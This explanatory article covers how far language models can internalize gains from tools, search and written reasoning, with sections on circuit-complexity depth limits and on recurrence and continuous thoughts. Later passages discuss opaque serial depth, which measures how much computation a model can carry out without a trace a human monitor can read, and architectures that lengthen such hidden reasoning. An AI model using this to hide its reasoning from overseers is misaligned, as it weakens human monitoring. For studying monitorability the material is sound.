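# Which gains from search and tools a model can internalize, and which it cannot

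## What it means to internalize a search or a tool

Large language models usually do better on hard questions when they have help, such as a calculator, a web search, a program that runs the code they write, or the chance to make many attempts and keep the best. Developers often train a model on the results, hoping it will then need less help. A model has internalized the search or the tool if, after this training, it can get the same results with less help than before.

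A model can internalize some gains from search and tools almost completely and others hardly at all. Chess networks have absorbed much of the lookahead that older chess programs carried out move by move, but a model can't learn from practice who won last night's match. This difference matters when judging what a model can do, because the model can perform very differently in tests with and without search or tools, and the next round of training may or may not close the gap.

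### The model and what surrounds it

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation that depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The network reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. To choose the next token, it turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. One run from input to next token is called a forward pass. The network then adds the new token to the text and runs again.

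Most models have a fixed number of layers, so a forward pass has as many stages for an easy question as for a hard one, though there are exceptions. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once in a forward pass.

A model can also get more stages by writing. Its chain of thought is the text it produces before its answer, and because that text becomes part of the input, later steps can build on earlier ones. Long multiplication is the usual example. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024), a model multiplies 12 × 34 by writing 48 (12 × 4) and 360 (12 × 30) before it gives the sum, 408. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) divides multiplication into smaller steps: multiplying two single digits, adding the carry, picking out one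 digit of a number, and attaching a digit to the left of another. Each step is easy, but doing dozens of them without writing anything down is hard.

A tool is a program outside the network, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, that the model calls by writing a request. The model then reads the result as text. An orchestrated system is a model together with whatever surrounds it, which may include tools, stored documents, repeated calls, other models and checkers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into the model, a stock of reusable artifacts (notes, skills, programs) and a harness, the control logic that determines what to run, when to check a result and when to try again.

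Many of these systems exploit the randomness with which models usually pick tokens, which means the same question can produce different answers on different runs. A majority vote takes the most common answer. Best-of-N draws N answers and keeps the one that a verifier rates highest. A verifier is anything that evaluates a proposed answer, such as a proof checker, a test suite or an experiment. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a model gets a question right one time in ten and its attempts are independent. Then pass@10 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65%, and pass@50 is above 99%. Best-of-50 matches pass@50 only if the verifier always selects a correct answer when there is one. A majority vote will probably fail if the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

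Finally, distillation means training a model to imitate the outputs of another model, program or system. For example, the survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes systems in which a planner, a tool caller and a verifier work together to produce worked solutions. A single student model then trains on those solutions. One such project kept 16,433 solutions after filtering out trivial and wrong ones.

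### Four levels of help

| Level | What the model may use | How it multiplies two nine-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; it answers at once | Gives the digits of the product straight away |
| 2 | A chain of thought | Writes out the partial products, then the answer |
| 3 | Tools as well | Writes a line of code and copies the result |
| 4 | The full orchestrated system | Makes several attempts, by hand or by code, and checks them against each other |

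(A long answer takes several forward passes even at level 1, but the model writes no working along the way.)

A claim such as "multiplication will not internalize" needs to name a level, because a model can fail at a task at one level and succeed at another. Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million weights and is tiny by current standards, to multiply pairs of nine-digit numbers. Its accuracy was 0.00 when they trained it on questions and bare answers (level 1) and 1.00 when they trained it to write out the steps (level 2).

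Even the earlier accuracy of zero at level 1 depended on how the network was trained. Deng and colleagues took the model that wrote out its steps, deleted the first few tokens of the working from the training examples, and trained it a little more. They repeated this, deleting a few more tokens each time, until no working remained. The resulting model answered immediately, with an accuracy of 0.99.

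Results at level 1 also vary widely between models. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 recent models four-digit multiplications to answer immediately, with ten solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy ranged from 31.5% for GLM-4.7 to 99.3% for Qwen3.5-397B, though the researchers caution against ranking the models by these scores because they could not control how each provider runs its model. Results also vary outside arithmetic. One of Subramani's questions requires a model to work out which grain is used to make sake, take the first three letters of its English name, and give the surname of a famous physicist whose first name begins with them. With no written reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on all 20 tries and GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 20.

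A model's results at a given level also depend on the prompt. In a small demonstration in *Large Language Models* (2026), a model without instructions on method got only one of three products right, giving 299 × 89 as 26,911 instead of 26,611. With a step-by-step method in its prompt, it got all three right.

Papers use "internalize" for movement between different pairs of levels, causing some confusion. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) applies the word to models that have learned to plan and make their own tool calls, which an outside script used to direct. That is a move from level 4 to level 3, and the model still uses the tool. Luo and colleagues use a stricter test, which is whether the model can still act correctly after the resource is taken away. In their example, two models train on the same repair procedure. One learns to carry out the repair, while the other learns only to recognize which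 failures call for the procedure and then looks it up. Both do well while the procedure is on file, but only the first is sure to cope if someone deletes it. Experimenters can guard against the confusion by giving the comparison models the same tools. *From Collaboration to Capability* (2026), which distills a system of several expert models into one compact model, includes additional distilled models to control for access to Python.

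### Measuring how much carries over

The internalization ratio puts a number on the outcome:

ratio = (trained model's score − starting score) ÷ (full system's score − starting score)

The denominator is the assistance gap, the difference between the score with help and the score at a stated lower level. The ratio is 0 if training recovered none of the gap and 1 if it recovered all of it.

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) provides a simple example. Gan and Isola made 5,000 copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, each with slight random changes to its weights. They scored every copy on 200 training questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and kept the best 50. These 50 copies each answer a new question, and a majority vote decides the final answer.

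The original model scores 58.8% on GSM8K and the ensemble of 50 scores 76.4%. Since the ensemble takes fifty times as much computation to run, Gan and Isola tried to distill it into the original model. The 50 models wrote 25,000 responses to 500 training questions. The researchers kept only hard examples, where more than half of eight candidate answers were wrong, and trained the original model on the reasoning and the final answers. This took about 2% of the computation used to search for the 50 models. The distilled model scores 74.9%, so it kept 16.1 points of the ensemble's 17.6-point gain, a ratio of 0.91. For the 3-billion-weight version of the same model, the original scores 79.8%, the ensemble 87.1% and the distilled model 84.3%, a ratio of 0.62.

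The student still writes out its reasoning before it answers, because it was trained to, so both ratios belong to level 2. One chain of thought can provide most of the gain from fifty, but the ratios don't measure how well the student would do if it had to answer immediately.

It is an easy case for several reasons. Every teacher is a near copy of the student. The models get no outside information when they face a new question, and each answer is a single number, so a vote is enough to combine them. Part of the gain also comes from putting answers in the right format, which is about the easiest thing a model could internalize. When Gan and Isola broke down the improvement of a 3-billion-weight ensemble, 19.0 points came from answers that the original model had right but had formatted wrongly, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. (These points cannot be subtracted from the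 scores above, because they come from marking with a strict checker, under which the original model scored only about 56%.)

The two results show weaknesses in the ratio. When the gap is small, a small change in the student's score changes the ratio a lot. At 3 billion weights, one extra point for the student would raise it by 0.14. The ratio also depends on which system counts as the full one. Gan and Isola report a different ensemble of the smaller model, found by an evolutionary search, that scores 80.4%. Measured against that ensemble, the same student would have a ratio of 0.75.

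The choice of starting score matters even more. That score can come from the model before any training on the task, or from the same model after ordinary training. Gan and Isola start from the untouched model. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that involves no ensemble, raises that model to 72.1% with a single answer per question, three quarters of the way to the ensemble's score. Voting over 50 answers from the untouched model gives 69.1%. The ratio is 0.91 counted from the untouched model but 0.65 counted from 72.1%, so the higher ratio does not show that the student took nine tenths of its gain from the ensemble in particular.

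Deng and colleagues use the stricter starting point, a model trained on the same task without written steps. Their GSM8K results, with written steps standing in for the full system, give these ratios at level 1:

| Model | Trained to answer at once | Trained with written steps | After gradual removal of the steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
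| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

Phi-3 kept the least, even though it had the most to gain, and the scores alone are not enough to tell why. The method may suit Phi-3 poorly, or the model may need the written steps for computation that its layers cannot do in a single pass.

### Four reasons a gain may resist

Sometimes a model lacks the information it needs, and reasoning for longer won't help. If a pharmacy changed its hours last week, for example, a model can't work out whether it is open tonight. Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data, and a search tool supplies what came later. A developer can train last week's change into the weights, but later changes will still be missing. Luo and colleagues therefore assign exact or changing knowledge to outside resources, and use the weights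 for frequent behaviour that has to be fast.

In other cases the model has all the information but cannot fit the computation into its layers. For example, a coin is under one of five cups, and the model is given a written list of several hundred swaps. Anyone can find the coin by following the list one swap at a time. But each step needs the result of the one before, and a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it must answer. The length of this chain of dependent steps is the task's serial depth. The obstacle applies only at the level where the model must answer without writing out intermediate steps, since a model that may write down the coin's position after every swap can get past it.

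A model can also fail to internalize a gain because training doesn't find a solution that exists. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025), standard training on four-digit multiplication left a two-layer network below 1% accuracy, and a twelve-layer network did no better. Training that gradually removed written steps brought the two-layer network to 100%, so suitable weights existed. Under standard training, the network soon learned the digits at the two ends of the product but never learned most of the middle ones, which depend on many pairs of digits at once. Bai and colleagues then added a training signal that made the network predict the running sum. According to the University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, a plain-language account of the work, this raised accuracy to 99% without any written steps.

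The mix of training examples can have a similar effect at level 2. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports that models quickly learn to multiply when every example shows the intermediate steps, but stay close to 0% accuracy throughout this phase of training when only a small share do.

The last obstacle is that internalizing a skill may not be worth the training. A patient person could learn to take square roots to eight decimal places by hand, but hardly anyone does, because using a calculator takes less effort than practicing. For a model, whether the training is worthwhile depends mostly on how often the skill is needed. Luo and colleagues point out that internalizing a frequently used procedure saves looking it up each time, but makes an exact instruction harder to inspect or change. The savings can be large. On nine-digit multiplication,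 the GPT-2 Small that answers at once is 11 times as fast as the one that writes its steps. For a calculation that comes up twice a year, training would take more resources than it saved. A model could still internalize such a calculation, and doing so could become worthwhile if training gets cheaper or the tool gets more expensive.

These obstacles call for different remedies, but they can look identical from outside. In particular, a failed training run cannot by itself show whether the computation does not fit in the network or training missed a solution that does. GPT-2 Small could not internalize all the steps of eleven-digit multiplication, and Deng and colleagues attribute failures of this sort to the model's limited capacity. Yet they also cite earlier work that used a method specific to arithmetic to train a GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to fourteen digits, so a network of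 that size apparently had enough capacity.

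## Why a fixed number of layers limits step-by-step computation

When a training run fails, a better one might still succeed. A proof about the network itself can rule that out, because it covers every possible setting of the weights, including settings that no training method has ever found. For serial depth, theorists have an argument of this kind:

1. A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is.
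2. Take a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. It can compute only what certain shallow circuits can compute. Theorists call this class of problems TC0.
3. Some step-by-step problems need deeper circuits.
4. Training changes the weights and nothing else. So no training can make the transformer solve those problems in a single forward pass at every input size.

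Researchers have proved the link between transformers and shallow circuits, but the claim that certain step-by-step problems need deeper circuits is still a conjecture, though a widely held one. Even if it is true, the limit applies to solving a problem at every input size. Real inputs are short, so a model with a fixed number of layers may still be able to solve the problem in practice.

### Layers as circuits

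A Boolean circuit turns input bits into output bits by passing them through simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if any of them is, and a NOT gate flips its input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so depth measures how long the circuit takes when there is enough hardware to run them in parallel.

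Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for every length n and ask how size and depth grow with n. In the three classes below, size can grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

| Class | Depth | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant | NOT, plus AND and OR with any number of inputs |
| TC0 | Constant | The same, plus majority gates |
| NC1 | Proportional to log n | NOT, plus AND and OR with two inputs |

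A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which is a simple form of counting. TC0 circuits can tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of 1s, which AC0 circuits can't do. NC1 contains everything in TC0, but nobody has proved that it contains anything more.

In each transformer layer, attention gives every token a weighted average of information from the tokens so far, and a small network then processes each token's numbers separately. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can do all of this arithmetic on rounded numbers. Stacking a fixed number of layers multiplies the depth by a fixed amount, so a longer input makes the circuit wider but no deeper. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys the proofs that place such transformers within TC0. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently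 Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit, AC0, for transformers that store each number in a small, fixed number of bits however long the input gets.

TC0 includes division and the addition or multiplication of any number of binary integers, according to *Compressed Subsequence Checking is PSPACE-complete* (2026). People add long numbers from right to left because of the carries. A circuit can instead handle every position at once, by checking whether a carry starts somewhere to the right and whether every digit in between passes it on. Yuan and colleagues list multi-digit addition among the things a fixed-depth transformer can't do, which must be a mistake if the limit is TC0. Since multiplication is also in TC0, the depth argument gives no reason to think that a single pass can't do long multiplication.

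### Shuffles and squarings

The coin under five cups is a better candidate. Suppose each item in the list is a shuffle of all five cups, meaning a rule for which cup goes where. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible shuffles, counting the one that leaves everything in place. The obvious way to find the final arrangement is to combine the first shuffle with the second, combine the result with the third, and so on, which takes n − 1 steps for n shuffles.

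The shuffles can be combined faster in parallel, because grouping them differently doesn't change the result. One worker can combine the first and second while another combines the third and fourth, and then they can combine the results in pairs. Sixteen shuffles become eight, then four, then two, then one, which takes four rounds instead of 15 steps. With 1,024 shuffles, it takes ten rounds instead of 1,023 steps. Each combination is a lookup in a fixed table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries, so the total depth for n shuffles is proportional to log₂ n, which puts the problem in NC1.

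The number of rounds grows slowly, but TC0 allows only constant depth. There is probably no method that avoids this growth. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) uses a theorem from the 1980s that this problem is NC1-complete, so a constant-depth solution would give constant-depth solutions to everything in NC1. The problem remains NC1-complete even if the list uses only the 60 shuffles that amount to an even number of swaps. With four cups or fewer, the shuffles have a simpler algebraic structure and TC0 circuits are enough.

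Random lists of shuffles are about as hard as the worst ones, because any list can be disguised as a random one. The disguise inserts a random shuffle followed by its reverse between each shuffle and the next, then adds one more random shuffle at the end. The inserted pairs cancel, so undoing the final shuffle gives the original list's result, but after each inserted shuffle is merged with its neighbour, the list looks completely random. A network that got most random lists right could therefore solve the worst ones too, by solving several disguised copies and taking the most common answer. *Ceiling of a Task* derives hardness on random lists in this setting from a slightly stronger assumption than TC0 ≠ NC1, that shallow circuits fail at every large length and not just at infinitely many.

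Iterated squaring seems to be far more serial. It starts with a number, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by some fixed N, and repeats. With N = 77 and a start of 3, the results cycle through 9, 4, 16 and 25. This small case has shortcuts, because the cycle is easy to spot and anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can calculate how far to jump ahead. When N has hundreds of digits and its factors are secret, no comparable shortcut is known, so 1,024 squarings take about 1,024 steps in sequence.

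Pairing doesn't help with repeated squaring because two squarings combine into a fourth power, which still takes two multiplications, one after the other. It works for shuffles because any two combine into another of the same 120, which is no harder to apply than either one.

### How written steps remove the limit

Everything so far applies at level 1, where the model answers at once. Li and colleagues also proved what happens when it may write. A transformer with a constant number of layers and constant precision can, by writing T steps, solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. (The list of numbers it keeps for each token has to grow slightly, in proportion to log n.)

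The construction evaluates the circuit one gate at a time and records each gate's output as a token. To produce the next token, the model reads the tokens that hold the next gate's inputs, applies AND, OR or NOT, and writes the result. The chain of dependent results can be as long as the text, even though every forward pass is shallow.

If the number of chain-of-thought steps can grow as any fixed power of n, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. For the shuffles, a number of steps proportional to n is enough. With only about log n steps, the constant-precision transformer still can't get beyond AC0.

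The number of written tokens in the theorem depends on the number of gates, so a circuit with a million gates and a depth of ten could require a million tokens, even though most of that work could happen in parallel. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist. A developer would still have to find them by training, and the weights would, in effect, have to encode the right circuit for each input length.

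In experiments, Li and colleagues found such weights for small transformers. They trained them on large amounts of synthetic data for four tasks: modular addition, composing shuffles of five objects, iterated squaring, and evaluating a circuit from its description. Some networks wrote a chain of thought, some answered directly, and some received hints but wrote no chain of thought. Modular addition is in TC0, and a single layer could solve its simplest version, deciding whether a sum is odd or even, without a chain of thought. On the other three tasks, networks without a chain of thought needed many layers or failed, while networks that wrote one succeeded with a few layers.

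### Measuring the depth of a real network

TC0 does not distinguish 20 layers from 20,000, since both are constants, so comparing actual models requires a numerical measure of depth. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) at Google DeepMind proposed one in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They wanted to know how much reasoning a model could do without leaving a trace that a human monitor could read.

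A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation that can take place between points people can read. For an ordinary language model, these points are the input tokens and every token it writes. More exactly, opaque serial depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that produces the same outputs, where the circuit's size may grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of weights. Without the size limit, a giant table listing the right output for every possible input would count as a shallow circuit, and the measure would be useless.

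The gates in these circuits operate on whole numbers or fractions instead of single bits. Adding two numbers, multiplying them, or taking the larger one uses one unit of depth. Applying a function to one number, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, also uses one unit. Adding up a longer list takes several rounds, for the same reason that combining shuffles does. Four numbers take two rounds, and 1,024 take ten.

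Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1) and applies a ReLU (1), for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four values by weights (1), adds the four products (2) and applies a ReLU (1), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds them (2), for a depth of 3.

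The total depth is 9. The network has 20 hidden-layer weights and eight hidden units, but units in the same layer compute in parallel, so widening a layer adds depth only by making the sums longer.

The same counting gives a formula for a transformer with L layers, T tokens and D numbers per token. Sums over a token's own numbers take about log D rounds, and attention also needs sums over all the tokens, which take log₂ T. The depth is therefore O(L(log T + log D)), meaning that it grows no faster than a constant times that expression. Doubling the number of layers roughly doubles it, while doubling the length of the input adds only a few units per layer. (Recurrent designs are different, because their depth can grow in proportion to the number of tokens.)

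For Google's Gemma 3 models the researchers calculated these upper bounds by hand:

| Model | Formula | Depth at the longest input |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Input length contributes only 340 of the largest model's 11,662 units of depth, or about 3%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates depth bounds for any network. Its results suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, probably have less depth than models that use all of them.

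A computation that needs more than 11,662 of these elementary steps in sequence can't happen within one forward pass of Gemma 3 27B, but this doesn't mean the model can reason for 11,662 steps before it writes a word. The count is the depth of one particular circuit, the network as its designers laid it out. A shallower circuit may compute the same function, and finding the shallowest one is usually intractable. The count also doesn't depend on the weights, so it would still be 11,662 if every weight were zero and the network computed nothing of interest. And much of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers, which isn't a series of inferences. Experiments are needed to find out how much of the available depth a trained model uses.

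### Short inputs and large tables

The TC0 result is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as inputs grow without limit. It doesn't give the input length at which a particular network starts to fail. A real model has a maximum input length, so there are finitely many possible inputs, and in principle an enormous table could hold all the answers.

Three shuffles of five cups have 120³ = 1,728,000 possible combinations, and a large network might well store a table of that size. Sixteen shuffles have about 2 × 10³³, which no network could store. But a partial table can still replace some depth on long lists. A network that has memorized the result of every sequence of four shuffles, about 207 million entries, can combine four at a time, so 1,024 shuffles take five rounds instead of ten.

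Even without such tricks, the shuffles are a weaker obstacle than their prominence in the theory suggests. If a network needs two layers for each round of pairing, a model with 28 layers, such as Qwen-2.5-7B, could complete 14 rounds, enough for 16,384 shuffles. Few documents contain a list that long. If such a model fails on 50 shuffles when it must answer immediately, the cause is probably that training hasn't led it to the pairing method, rather than that it has too few layers.

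Li and colleagues' own results call for similar caution. Their AC0 theorem implies that no transformer with constant precision can tell odd from even at every length, yet their one-layer network did so at the lengths they tried.

There is a depth limit that doesn't rest on any conjecture, but it is even further from practice. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, describes a 2024 theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu about applying a series of functions one after another. Let a transformer have L layers, with H attention heads per layer, d numbers per head and p bits per number. It can't apply L functions in sequence when

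H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where n is the length of the prompt. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the left side is 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344. The right side grows so slowly that it reaches this value only when n is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits. Prompts in ordinary tests have hundreds or thousands of tokens, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them.

The argument is much stronger for tasks that nobody knows how to parallelize, such as squaring a long number a thousand times in succession. Lookup tables don't help much because there are too many possible inputs, and neither does combining steps in pairs, so a model with a few dozen layers would have to fit dozens of squarings into each layer. Most of what people ask language models to do, such as recalling a fact, classifying a document or adding a column of figures, divides into parts that can run at the same time.

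### Whether the conjectures survived 2026

The shuffle example also requires TC0 and NC1 to be different classes. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes this separation as widely believed but unproven. Theorists seem far from a proof. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), they lack strong lower bounds even for threshold circuits of depth three.

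TC0 versus NC1 still appears to be open as of early December. AI systems have settled several old questions in complexity theory since June, and some of the new results sound close to it. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published independent proofs on November 23 that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. That result concerns how efficiently arithmetic operations can evaluate certain polynomials, and it leaves open the power of constant-depth threshold circuits.

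The next day, OpenAI released a paper on matrix multiplication, and outside researchers later noticed a second result in it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that they read it as showing that any circuit that checks a list of n items for duplicates needs at least n(log n)ᵃ gates for some positive a, and that independent specialists have yet to verify this part of the paper. Earlier bounds for general circuits on comparable problems had grown only in proportion to n. But the new bound is on the number of gates, and a circuit can find duplicates at low depth by comparing every pair of items at once.

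A third announcement is a reason for caution about every conjecture of this type. The exponential time hypothesis holds, roughly, that for certain hard problems no method does much better than checking almost all the candidate answers. A large body of research has relied on it for some 25 years. *Shock, vindication, regret*, in The Standard, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in 2026 that one of their models had disproved it. The two computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis and a third who had long doubted it are helping to organize an independent review of the claimed disproofs.

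If TC0 and NC1 were equal, a fixed number of layers could in principle handle shuffles of any length. The argument that they can't evaluate arbitrary circuits would still hold, because it rests on a safer assumption. Evaluating an arbitrary circuit is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time, so if TC0 included it, every such problem could be solved in constant parallel time. That would be far more surprising than TC0 equalling NC1. The limit on iterated squaring would also remain unless somebody found a shortcut.

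### What language models do without writing

The theorems don't give a failure point for real models. In a study published in August 2026, Kurtulush tested whether accuracy falls as the chain of dependent steps gets longer, using Qwen-2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights and a Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion. Each model answered 800 questions from each of four benchmarks and all 164 from a fifth. It had to answer directly in one condition, usually within 32 tokens, and could write a chain of thought of up to 2,048 tokens in the other.

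On two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and the harder MATH, writing the steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points. On MMLU, which consists of exam questions, and ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions, it added between 0 and 4.6 points. Kurtulush had predicted that writing the steps would harm performance on these shallower questions, but it didn't. On the fifth benchmark, HumanEval, which asks for short Python programs, results ranged from a loss of 28.7 points for the smallest model to a gain of 23.2 for the largest. The direct condition there allowed 256 tokens because writing a program takes many tokens, so it was a weak test of a single pass.

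The comparison within each mathematics benchmark is more informative. Kurtulush estimated the depth of each problem by counting calculator steps in GSM8K and equations in MATH. These are the accuracies for the 32-billion-weight Qwen model, in percent:

| | 1 step | 2–3 steps | 4–6 steps | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct answer | 54.2 | 53.8 | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 97.9 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
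| MATH, direct answer | 45.5 | 31.0 | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| MATH, chain of thought | 88.3 | 88.4 | 85.1 | 82.7 |

If longer problems were simply harder in every way, both conditions should get much worse from left to right. Only the direct answers do. On GSM8K they hold steady up to three steps and then drop sharply, which is roughly what a limit on sequential work would look like. The last GSM8K column is weak evidence, though, since it contains 14 problems, of which the model got one right by direct answer. (The paper also gives a breakdown for HumanEval, but its direct-answer figures are far too low to fit the overall score of 62.2%, so they deserve no weight.)

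Memorized answers don't explain the pattern. When Kurtulush switched to GSM-Symbolic, a variant of GSM8K with different names and numbers, the advantage of writing out a chain of thought was still 60 to 65 points for all three models. But a chain of thought gives the model more computation as well as a place to store intermediate results, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two effects.

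Kurtulush's experiment also can't show how much training could help, because the models were never trained to answer without working. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model got 23.1% of GSM8K problems right by direct answer, whereas Mistral 7B reached 51% in the experiment by Deng and colleagues, after training that gradually removed the written steps. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but a steep drop in a model without such training doesn't establish a limit. Size also matters, since the larger Qwen model got 39.9%. Kurtulush describes GSM8K and MATH as "P-complete", the theorists' term for the hardest problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. But that term applies to families of problems whose size can grow without limit, and a GSM8K problem has between two and eight steps.

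A second study from 2026, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, examines whether a model works out the whole solution internally before writing it down or depends on the writing to get from one step to the next. Xu, Yu and colleagues built a probe called Tele-Lens, which takes the network's internal numbers at each point in a chain of thought and tries to predict what comes later, including the next few words, the length of the remaining reasoning and the final answer.

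*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* reports that long-range plans were mostly absent. On multi-step tasks, the probe could identify the final answer only near the end, after the model had written out the relevant steps. Its predictions of upcoming words got worse quickly with distance, and its predictions of total length were unreliable. It sometimes detected a rough sense of the answer early in the chain, particularly for questions about meaning. Even on simpler tasks, its reading settled only towards the end.

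Using the early signal, Xu and colleagues could skip the chain of thought for 12.4% of questions in MMLU and 16.2% in CSQA, a test of common sense, with an overall accuracy loss of only 0.03. Skipping was safe for questions that needed little sequential work.

This is good evidence of what models usually do, but weaker evidence of what their layers could do. One task was to decide whether a digit appears an even number of times in a sequence. That problem is in TC0, and a single layer was enough to solve it in Li and colleagues' experiments, yet the model did not determine the answer until it had written out the count. Because it could write, it did not need to find the answer earlier. Xu and colleagues also found that the early signals were less accurate than the same models' answers when they had to respond without a chain of thought. Models can evidently do more in their layers than they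 do when they can write out their reasoning, so a probe of ordinary reasoning will tend to underestimate what they could internalize.

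## Recurrence and hidden reasoning as ways around the depth limit

The depth argument assumes that information can return to the first layer only as written text, which is true of an ordinary transformer. Layer 10 can use what layer 9 computed for earlier tokens, but layer 1 can't use anything layer 10 computed, because hidden results move only up through the layers or forward to later tokens. Only the token the model picks at the end of a forward pass returns to the first layer. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that choice carries at most about 17 bits, while the network's state at that point consists of thousands of numbers.

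Several newer designs let a model do more sequential steps without writing them out. A task that needs too many sequential steps for one model's forward pass may therefore fit in its successor's.

### Looping the same layers

Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives an example of a four-layer looped transformer that runs layers 2 and 3 three times (1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4), so the data go through eight layers of processing with only four layers of weights.

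The bound for ordinary transformers, O(L(log T + log D)), still holds if L counts a layer each time it runs. According to Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, repeating the whole forward pass k times multiplies the depth by k. So 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 layers run once.

A model with a fixed number of loops still has a fixed number of layers, so the theoretical limit on ordinary transformers applies to it too. Escaping the limit requires the number of loops to grow with the input. For the cup shuffles, it can grow slowly. If each loop does one round of pairing, ten loops can combine 1,024 shuffles and eleven can combine 2,048. For repeated squaring, the number of loops would have to grow faster, in proportion to the number of squarings.

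### Recurrent blocks

A recurrent block keeps a running state. At each token, it combines the state with the new input and passes the result to the same layer at the next token. One such block could track the cups by storing their current arrangement and updating it after every shuffle, without writing anything down.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound the depth of networks built from these blocks at O((L + T) log D). A hidden path can go up a layer, at most L times, or across to the next token, at most T times, and each move adds about log D to the depth. L and T are added because the path can't go back down through the layers. The extra depth also depends on how many tokens there are to read. A prompt for 1,024 squarings may be only a line long, so a recurrent block has few extra steps in which to do them.

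Some popular recurrent designs have much less depth than this bound allows. Mamba normally updates its state one token at a time, but its updates can be combined in pairs, as shuffles can, which adds only a logarithmic amount of depth. Redwood Research says that DeltaNet, the kind of block used in Kimi-K3, similarly has moderately more depth than an ordinary transformer.

### Continuous thoughts

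In a written chain of thought, the network reduces its final hidden state to one token and then reads that token back in. Coconut, a method from Meta, skips the token. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that the network uses the final hidden state directly as the next input, in place of the list of numbers that represents a word. This state is called a continuous thought. Because the model hasn't chosen a word, the state could in principle hold several possible next steps at once, instead of the single step that would be written out.

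The hidden path now runs through all L layers, then returns to the first layer and repeats for each thought. With T_cot thoughts, the bound on its depth is O(L × T_cot × (log T + log D)), so a thousand thoughts give about a thousand times the depth of a single pass.

A written chain of a thousand tokens has about the same total depth, so continuous thoughts let a model do equally long computations without writing them out, but not longer ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the thoughts as opaque because they assume people can't read them, though they mention that methods for translating hidden states into words might weaken that assumption.

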